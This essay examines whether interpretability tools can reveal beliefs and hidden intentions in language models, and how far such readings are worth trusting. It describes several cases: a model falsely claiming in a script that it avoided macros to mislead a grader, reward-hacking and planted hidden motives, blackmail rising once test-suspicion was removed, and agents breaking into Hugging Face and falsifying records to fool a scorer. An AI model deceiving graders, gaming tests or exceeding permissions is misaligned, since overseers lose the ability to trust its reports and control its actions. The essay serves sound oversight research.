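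The words would fit a model that was planning blackmail, one that saw the opportunity and rejected it, or one that had guessed what the testers were looking for. Chalmers illustrates this problem with "kill" and "humans". A list of active concepts doesn't show what proposition they form, or whether the model intends it, fears it or is only considering it.

### A log of thoughts

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal for research. A thought logger would take the facts about an AI system's computation and produce a running list of its attitudes. A log for a chess program, adapted from his, might read:

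- Goal: to win this game.
- Judgement (80 per cent confident): moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.
- Action: moves the queen to f8.

Each line gives both an attitude and its content. A log of Ruth's Tuesday evening would therefore have separate entries for considering the lie and for intending it. Chalmers would also like logs to record reasons by linking an attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Ruth's log might then link her intention to her fear of her manager, which her own explanation left out.

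No log of a mind's attitudes could be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or it is Tuesday, and so on forever. Chalmers suggests recording only the active attitudes, or the most important ones.

Researchers can already produce fragments of such a log. Feng and colleagues gave a model short texts about where people live. They used one probe to find the names, another to find the countries, and a third to work out which name the model had connected to which country. Together, the probes recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, rather than just the concepts *Greg* and *Italy*, but they only work for kinds of facts chosen in advance. Attitudes are harder to read because researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe, and while they can look up whether a sentence is true, they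 can't look up whether a model aims to make it true.

### Information and use

A thought logger also needs a rule for deciding what an internal state is about. Chalmers describes two principles that most philosophical theories rely on. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it carries information about. For example, some cells in the visual system represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such edges are present. According to the use principle, a state represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. When researchers strengthened one direction in an earlier Claude model, the model talked obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge, which is evidence that the direction represents the bridge.

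Explaining what an internal state represents by the information it carries works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. Explaining it by how the state is used works better for abstract ideas, but often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories therefore combine the two, as the Othello experiments did by reading the model's internal representation of the board with probes and then editing it.

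A well-known method for editing facts in a model relies almost entirely on finding what the model uses to produce them. Kevin Meng and colleagues found the part of a model that mattered most when it said the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed that part so the model said Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when it had to complete "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could do both, so the edit probably changed something narrower than a belief.

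How a model uses information is especially important for finding intentions. A model that notices a deception and a model that plans one may both have activations that carry information about deception, but those activations differ in what they cause. An intention to deceive should set off a search for ways to do it, while noticing a deception might lead the model to report it.

### Tests for belief and intention

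Friedman and Duede summarise four conditions that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed for calling one of a model's representations a belief. The representation should usually be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. It should also be coherent with the model's other representations, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the model's output.

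Friedman and Duede think the best work on truth directions supports accuracy and uniformity. The finding that one direction classifies statements and their negations consistently is also some evidence of a very simple kind of coherence. The evidence on use is disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it unclear, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that pushing activations along a truth direction made models treat false statements as true. They also quote Herrmann and Levinstein as saying that a representation can meet the conditions to different degrees, so there may be no sharp line between having a belief and lacking one.

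Iwan Williams has drawn up a similar list for intention, based on Bratman's account. He applied it to two kinds of representation. A function vector is a pattern that a model forms after seeing a few examples of a task, and that makes it carry out the task. An output feature directly raises or lowers the probability of particular words, such as the rhyme at the end of a couplet. This table gives his verdicts, as Friedman and Duede report them:

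| Condition | What an intention does | Do the representations meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Brings the world into line with its content | Plausibly |
| Distance in time | Can concern the far future | They reach at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | Can leave open how to carry it out | Yes |
| Commitment | Settles the matter and resists reconsideration | Doubtful |
| Planning | Works together with other intentions in a plan | Only partly |

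Williams doubts that the representations involve commitment, because a model writing a rhyme may be on course to end a line with "hat" while "cat", which would also rhyme, still influences the words before it. He concludes that if these representations are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

Friedman and Duede reply that people make backup plans too. Suppose Ruth intends to say, falsely, that the project is on schedule, but words her slide so she can retreat to "nearly on schedule" if someone objects. The backup affects what she writes, and she still intends to lie. This is a good reply, but it only shows that the model could be influenced by "cat" and still be committed to "hat". To show that it is committed, researchers would need evidence that it has settled on "hat" and tends to stick to it.

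### A false flag

During Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview before its release in 2026, researchers examined a training transcript in which the model had to write a script without macros, shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and added a line to the script saying that it hadn't. It didn't explain why in its written output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions of its activations included reasoning about a grader and references to the line as a trick to mislead it.

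The false line is what we would expect from a model that intended to mislead a grader, and it would take effect only later, when the grader read the script. So the case fits the conditions of directive function and distance in time. There is much less evidence of commitment, because one transcript can't show whether the model would have kept using the trick if circumstances had changed. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to add such lines out of habit because scripts with them scored well in training, and that the verbalizer, itself a language model, produced a guess about the line's purpose.

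Researchers could test the description by editing it, as they did in the rhyme experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a simpler case. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that awarded points for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the points. The descriptions indicated that it knew even numbers earned a reward, suspected a test, and was still deciding between an odd and an even answer.

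The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a single token, the closing bracket of a tag that marked off the formula. When they used this change to steer the model at that token, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with random numbers. Unlike the edit in the rhyme experiment, this one didn't mention the answer it produced, so it probably changed something the model's choice depended on.

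This is good evidence that the descriptions captured what the model thought would earn points, which is more like a belief than an intention. It is still unclear whether the model wanted the points or read the formula as an instruction that overrode the user's request. As with Ruth's umbrella, different combinations of belief and desire would lead to the same action. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

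### A misreported result

In the audit of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to do a sum with a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool disagreed. Its instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's output, for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. A second method, which estimates how much different directions in a sparse autoencoder contribute to an output, supported this. A representation of "ends in 91", formed while the model was reading the question, contributed more to the output than one of "ends in 92" from the tool. References to deception and to a wrong result appeared in the descriptions only at the answer itself. Fraser-Taliente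 and colleagues therefore think the model was noticing a discrepancy, not carrying out a plan to deceive.

Williams and colleagues discuss the standard philosophical definition of deception, which is intentionally causing someone to believe something false. The user got the right answer to the sum, so the model could only have caused a false belief about the tool, such as that it had returned 491 or had worked normally. A model could leave a user with that belief simply because it was confident in its own arithmetic and treated the tool's error as not worth mentioning.

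The timing is some evidence for this innocent reading. If the model had planned to mislead the user, we might expect signs of the plan before the answer, as Ruth's plan showed on Wednesday when she removed the timeline. But the verbalizer can miss things, as it missed the model's written suspicions in the blackmail test. And Ruth could have lied without planning to.

The J-lens gives more reason to suspect concealment. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a case from the same audit in which Opus 4.6 also replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value without saying so. The word "hiding" appeared as the model called the tool, before the wrong result came back, and "secret" appeared just after the result. They attribute "hiding" to the instructions, which presented tool calls as private, and the same could be true of "secret". But signs of concealment before the answer make it harder to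 argue from timing that the model only noticed a discrepancy.

Even an early sign may not distinguish a decision from a temptation. In another case from the audit, Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in some code, failed, and started to invent one. It then wavered between going ahead with the fake bug and making another honest attempt. "Fake" appeared prominently in the J-lens readings throughout, so the word couldn't show which option the model would choose.

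### Models with a planted motive

In these audits, nobody knew what the model intended. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden motive and then testing whether their methods find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues created the best-known model of this kind, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5.

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which found that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

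Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate the planted-motive model. All the agents could talk to the model, and some could also search its training data or use a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Noticing an unexplained fondness for chocolate wasn't enough. The fictional study wasn't in either autoencoder's training data.

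| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the natural language autoencoder | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the motive, which earlier tools hadn't reliably made possible | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, including the fictional study | No benefit, because searching alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All stages | Agents won more often | No reliable improvement |

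Agents did better with only the first-stage data than with data from all the stages. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed the problem had started there. In a typical successful run without any data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions of it as an example of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder showed only the separate quirks, such as chocolate in recipes. The natural language autoencoder helped agents explain the quirks but not find significantly more of them.

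The result may depend on what the verbalizer already knew. It was trained from a copy of the planted-motive model, which had already learned about the fictional study. It could therefore have recognised the chocolate quirk and supplied the explanation from its own memory, even if the planted-motive model wasn't thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe. Auditors would still learn that the model knew about the biases, which is valuable, but not whether this knowledge guided the recipe.

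Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to another model with the same planted motive. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, whether the question was about banana bread, the model itself or 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the motive, and the older logit lens didn't reveal them in the model that had it. The J-lens clearly found a lasting effect of the training. But multiplying 17 by 23 offers no bias to exploit, so the words don't indicate an active plan there. They might also appear in a model that knew about the biases and tried to avoid exploiting them.

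### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues also investigated whether recognising a test affected how Sonnet 4.5, an ordinary commercial model without a planted motive, behaved in the blackmail scenario. They deleted the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and ran the scenario another 180 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7 per cent), compared with none before.

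This is strong evidence that suspecting a test helped keep the model from blackmail, but it doesn't show that the unaltered model secretly intended blackmail. Someone who would steal if she were sure nobody was watching has a worrying disposition, but she hasn't decided to steal. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The deletion may also have impaired other thinking, since a model that can't easily represent "hypothetical" or "experiment" might be worse at thinking through the consequences of its actions.

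### Motives that nobody planted

The planted motive may have been unusually easy to find because the model learned it from documents that described it in words, which left words for a verbalizer or the J-lens to pick up. A motive that develops because certain behaviour earns rewards might never have been put into words. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, as other automatic processing does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar worry that a model may respond to hidden triggers it cannot describe.

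The auditors also had help that they wouldn't have with an unknown motive. Earlier research on the planted-motive model had shown which layer represented reward-model biases, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tool on that layer. The output of versions trained on a later layer included particular biases but not the idea that connected them. The agents also had to explain the misalignment of a model that really was misaligned, so the results don't show how often an agent would report a hidden motive in a model without one.

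The closest evidence on unplanned motives comes from a model that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained on documents about ways to cheat, then rewarded for its performance on coding problems. The model learned to cheat on many of the problems and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. Later safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked on coding tasks as an agent.

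Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a program that checks credit-card numbers, to versions of this model from different stages of training. As the model began its answer, the J-lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which hardly ever appeared for a comparison model. These words became more common after the model learned to cheat and less common after the safety training. This is encouraging because the requests gave no hint of deception. But many of the words already appeared when the model had read the documents and had not yet been rewarded for cheating, so the J-lens may have been detecting what the model had read about as well as what it was inclined to do.

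These experiments give us reason to expect that similar methods would find some unplanned motives, especially ones a model can describe. They give us much less reason to treat a failure to find such a motive as evidence that the model has none.

### Do intentions show only in behaviour?

Friedman and Duede think that researchers who look inside models for beliefs and intentions are starting in the wrong place. They borrow an argument from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues, who doubt that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Researchers have to see birds flapping their wings before they can ask what feathers contribute. In another example, scientists studying weakly electric fish had used broad electrical signals to map one of the fish's responses. They realised that prey produce narrower signals, and found the mechanism that filters them, only after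 watching the fish hunt.

Friedman and Duede therefore recommend observing a model's behaviour while varying its training, standing instructions, prompts and tools, and how much of the conversation it can see. For the false flag, researchers could check whether Mythos Preview still adds the line when nobody will grade the script, when the grader ignores such lines, or when it can ask for permission to use a macro. If the line appeared only when it could fool a grader, that would be much better evidence of an intention to mislead than one description of one transcript.

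Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. They criticise a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that heads straight for some cheese in a maze seems to want it, but its goal could be to get that kind of cheese, to get any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The mouse's route may fit all of these slightly different goals.

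Looking inside the mouse wouldn't necessarily reveal its goal, according to Rajcic and Søgaard. Two systems could pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. A mouse may search for something yellow, and so find cheese, without representing it as cheese. To illustrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance.

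This experiment is weak evidence about intentions in language models. The probes used only the weights, whereas the J-lens and natural language autoencoders read activations while a model is working. Researchers can also study each model separately, as Anthropic does, even though different networks can do a task in different ways.

The argument about cheese is better, but it applies to people too. Ruth may intend to deceive the meeting, to protect her budget or to get through Thursday, and there may be no single correct description of her goal. We can still ask the narrower question of whether she means her colleagues to believe that the project is on time. Investigators of the false flag can likewise ask whether the model added the line so that a grader would believe it. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goals can be useful in practice, as long as researchers make their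 assumptions clear.

A representationalist can also reply that internal evidence makes up for a shortage of behavioural evidence. Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein's remark that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to them. That access is only to numbers, and researchers still have to work out what the numbers represent. Williams and colleagues reject the choice between internal and behavioural evidence. In their view, finding an internal component explains little until researchers show what it contributes to behaviour, which the best interpretability research already does by changing the component and watching what happens.

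Observing more behaviour also has a weakness, as Friedman and Duede recognise, because a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. If Sonnet 4.5 had recognised every version of the blackmail scenario as a test, researchers could have varied the scenario in dozens of ways and seen the model refuse each time. They had to change its activations to find out that it might behave differently, and they had to watch what it did to tell that the change mattered.

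## What is it worth to read another mind?

An auditor who finds signs of a hidden aim in an AI system usually has to decide what to do before she can be sure the aim exists. How much her reading of the system helps her depends on how common hidden aims are, how often her method is wrong, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### What does a warning mean?

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 AI systems has a hidden aim. A detector, which could be a probe or a tool that puts activations into words, catches 95 per cent of these systems and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. (The figures are invented, since nobody knows how common hidden aims are.) Out of 100,000 systems, the detector flags 95 of the 100 with a hidden aim and 999 of the 99,900 without one. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged systems, or about 9 per cent, have a hidden aim. The polygraph makes many more mistakes than this, so using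 it to look for a few spies among thousands of employees mostly flags innocent people.

The calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the test, the odds of a hidden aim are 1 to 999. A flag is 95 times as likely for a system with a hidden aim as for one without, so it raises the odds to 95 to 999. If a second detector is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, its flag multiplies the odds by 95 again, to 9,025 to 999, or a chance of about 90 per cent. The starting odds matter as much as the detector does. If 1 in 10 systems had a hidden aim, a single flag would raise the chance to 91 per cent.

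A clean result looks very reassuring in this example because it lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But researchers can measure a detector's catch rate only on systems whose aims they know, such as models with a planted motive. If the detector caught 95 per cent of planted motives but only 30 per cent of unplanted ones, a clean result would lower the chance of an unplanted motive only to about 1 in 1,400. The catch rate would also fall if a company trained its systems until the detector no longer flagged them, as happens with written reasoning.

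### When is a second reading worth paying for?

Two detectors rarely err independently. The J-lens picked up words about cheating in a model that had so far only read about it, and the same thing might well mislead a verbalizer. Suppose the second detector still flags only 1 per cent of all systems with no hidden aim, but flags half of those that the first wrongly flagged. The chance of a hidden aim after two flags is then 15 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the errors were independent.

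Whether 15 per cent is enough to act on depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that a system has a hidden aim, *H* the harm from leaving such a system in use, and *C* the cost of withdrawing a sound one. Leaving the system in use costs *pH* on average and withdrawing it costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so the auditor should withdraw it if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *C* is $20 million and *H* is $50 million, she should withdraw the system when *p* is above 29 per cent. One flag isn't enough, but two independent flags are. To find out how much she should pay for the second reading, we can compare the average cost of her mistakes with and without it. The table assumes that the second detector catches 95 per cent of hidden aims whatever the first one found:

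| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of a hidden aim after two flags | Most that the second reading is worth, per flagged system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 90% | $3.9 million |
| 10% | 47% | $2.3 million |
| 50% | 15% | Nothing |

The second reading in the last row can raise the chance from 9 per cent to 15 or lower it to about 1, but it is worth nothing to this auditor because she would leave the system in use either way.

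If a hidden aim could instead cause $500 million of harm, the threshold would fall to about 4 per cent, and she should withdraw the system after one flag unless she can get a second reading quickly. Often she can also do something cheaper while she waits. Cutting a system off from the internet for a week might cost $1 million, which is worth paying to prevent $50 million of harm if the chance of that harm is above 2 per cent. So if the chance is 9 per cent, she should restrict the system until someone has looked again, rather than scrap it.

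### When does it pay to be readable?

A mind can also benefit from being read, because other people will rely on a promise only if they can tell that it is sincere. David Gauthier, who thought a rational person could intend to drink Kavka's toxin, worked out in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) how readable people have to be to benefit in this way.

Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2/3, and if both defect, each gets 1/3. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each person gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so if both consider only their own payoff, they each get 1/3 instead of the 2/3 they could have had by cooperating.

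Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A conditional cooperator cooperates with those she takes to be conditional cooperators and defects against everyone else. An exploiter always defects. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. When two conditional cooperators meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a conditional cooperator meets an exploiter, she mistakes him for another conditional cooperator and cooperates with probability *q*.

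Everyone can count on at least 1/3 except a conditional cooperator who makes a mistake. She gains an extra 1/3 when she recognises another cooperator and loses 1/3 when an exploiter fools her, so her average payoff is

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

An exploiter gains an extra 2/3 whenever he fools a cooperator, so he averages

1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The first is larger than the second if *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, which is the same as

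*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*

If half the population are conditional cooperators, *r* is 1/2, and to do better than exploiters they must recognise each other more than three times as often as exploiters fool them. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, a cooperator averages 0.43 and an exploiter 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.3, the exploiter does better. The ratio *p*/*q* has to exceed 2 even when nearly everyone cooperates, and 11 when only a tenth of the population does, so cooperation is hard to get started among people who read each other badly.

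Gauthier's argument has two well-known problems. The first is the one Bratman raised about the toxin. Once the other person has decided to cooperate, a conditional cooperator would get more by defecting, so it is unclear why a rational person would carry out her part. The second is that exploiters gain by looking like cooperators. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued in "Deception and Reasons to Be Moral" (1989) that a good enough deceiver may do better by faking the disposition to cooperate than by having it.

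The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions help people to be honest and help others to recognize their honesty. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when it would make her richer. And because people can't blush at will or easily stop themselves from blushing, the outward signs of guilt are hard to fake. Frank expects honest people and cheats to coexist. When cheats are rare, people don't bother to look closely, so cheating is profitable. As cheats become common, people take more care.

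Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well strangers read each other. Groups of three talked for up to half an hour, then played a game with payoffs in the same proportions as Gauthier's. Each player chose privately and predicted what the other two would do. About 26 per cent of choices were defections. Players were right 57 per cent of the time when they predicted defection and 81 per cent of the time when they predicted cooperation. So the conversation helped them predict each other, although some of what they learned came from promises rather than faces.

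By Gauthier's standard, though, it was not useful enough. The same figures imply that players expected about 60 per cent of the defectors to cooperate. Even if cooperators had recognised each other every time, *p*/*q* would have been about 1.7, and with 74 per cent of people cooperating it needed to be above 2.3. Many players cooperated anyway, which suggests that they cared about more than their own payoff. People also usually know their colleagues for much longer than half an hour.

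Being readable has a disadvantage that Gauthier's game leaves out. If Ruth were bargaining with a contractor who could tell the most she was willing to pay, she would probably end up paying that much. She would like him to be able to tell that she means her promises but not how much she would pay, and she may not be able to choose what her face reveals, just as a machine may not be able to choose what its activations reveal.

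### Programs that read each other

A computer program can be made completely readable, because a player can hand over its code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed what follows from this in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). In his version of the game, each player submits a program that makes the choice for him, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose that both submit this one:

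- If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2/3. A player who submits anything else will face defection and get at most 1/3, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved a more general result, in which programs can sustain any average payoffs that give each player at least as much as he could guarantee himself. Readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation, because programs can also sustain mutual defection. A player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

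His program is fragile, because it defects if the other program's text has even one extra space. Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium" (2019) avoids this with a program that responds to what the other program does. It cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Without the *ε* chance of cooperating outright, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With it, one of the simulated programs eventually cooperates and the rest copy that, so the players get 2/3 each, even if they wrote their programs differently. A program that always defects gets only 1/3 + 2*ε*/3 against Oesterheld's, which is less than 2/3 as long as *ε* is below one half.

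These programs avoid both problems with Gauthier's argument. A program doesn't change its choice when its turn comes, and it can't falsely appear cooperative to a reader who has its complete code and can work out what the code does. Working that out can be hard. Anyone with a language model's weights has its complete "code", but nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the model will do. The players also need to know that the program they have read is the one that will run.

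### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. An early account by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. A month later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Based on the agents' messages and written reasoning, METR judged that they seemed to want mainly to understand how the test was scored.

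To pass, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves success. The best evidence for METR's reading is that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags for all their tasks days before the break-in. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag not obtained through the specified weakness. They called an agent that had seen its flag too early "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

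Many agents were also confident that their task was impossible, and often they were right. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so those tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. The agents hoped that records of other runs would show how the scorer worked. Most of the assignments from one of the main coordinating agents were about making a cheat look legitimate to the scorer. The agents' activity against Hugging Face fell once it had turned up little that would help with this, but that is weaker evidence of their aim because many of their runs ended at about the same time.

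The agents were worried about a scorer that didn't exist. According to METR, OpenAI had not switched on any check of how agents obtained their flags, and they could have passed by submitting the ones they had. As with Ruth's umbrella, an investigator could work out what the agents wanted only by discovering a false belief, which in this case they had written down. An investigator who knew how the test was really scored, and assumed that the agents knew it too, would have found the attack pointless or looked for a more sinister goal.

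The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they had wanted answers, the obvious remedy would be to guard the answers better. If they were trying to satisfy an imagined scorer on impossible tasks, companies should also remove such tasks and examine how training led the agents to work so hard for a passing score. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" drove their most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

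METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. One reason to trust this reasoning is that the agents put a lot of work into falsifying the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their thoughts. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning. When agents wrote about tampering, they always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and in the cases METR saw they never mentioned fooling people. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified actions, but those METR found were small and obvious tests.

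The investigators are a bigger worry. Three people had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and the analyst didn't clearly say this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies from the analysts but couldn't rule them out. It also couldn't question the research model that ran the other 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

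If the agents described their motives too kindly and the analysts tended to believe them, both readings share the same error, and their agreement adds little. The finding about the scorer is safer than most because it also rests on what the agents did. They kept working for days after they had the flags. The analysts' sympathy is more of a problem for METR's account of why agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of bounds. According to that account, they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

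### What have internal readings changed?

METR inferred the agents' motives from text. Anthropic has also used activations in its system cards, the assessments it publishes with new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it "experimented" with several interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's summary of its findings on Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive as it took them. A criminal court would use such evidence to distinguish a guilty mind from an honest mistake. It helps a developer in a similar way, because it suggests that explaining the rules to the model more clearly won't be enough.

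Behaviour has had more influence on the overall verdicts. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

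Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) supports its claim that the model is safer with an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated situations. Anthropic had recently extended its tests to cover impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, but says the tests still have limits. METR (2026) also tested the model before release, but looked at how much it could speed up AI research and didn't try to assess its alignment.

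The monitoring scores that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra came from the model's written reasoning and other output, not from its activations.

An explanation such as the one for Mythos 5 can be valuable without an error rate, because engineers can use it to decide where to look next. Deciding whether to release a model takes more information. The auditor in the example could work out what her second reading was worth only because she knew how often each detector was wrong, how much their mistakes overlapped and what result would make her withdraw the system. A company could estimate the error rates and the overlap on models with planted motives, and it could announce before running the test what result would make it withdraw the system.
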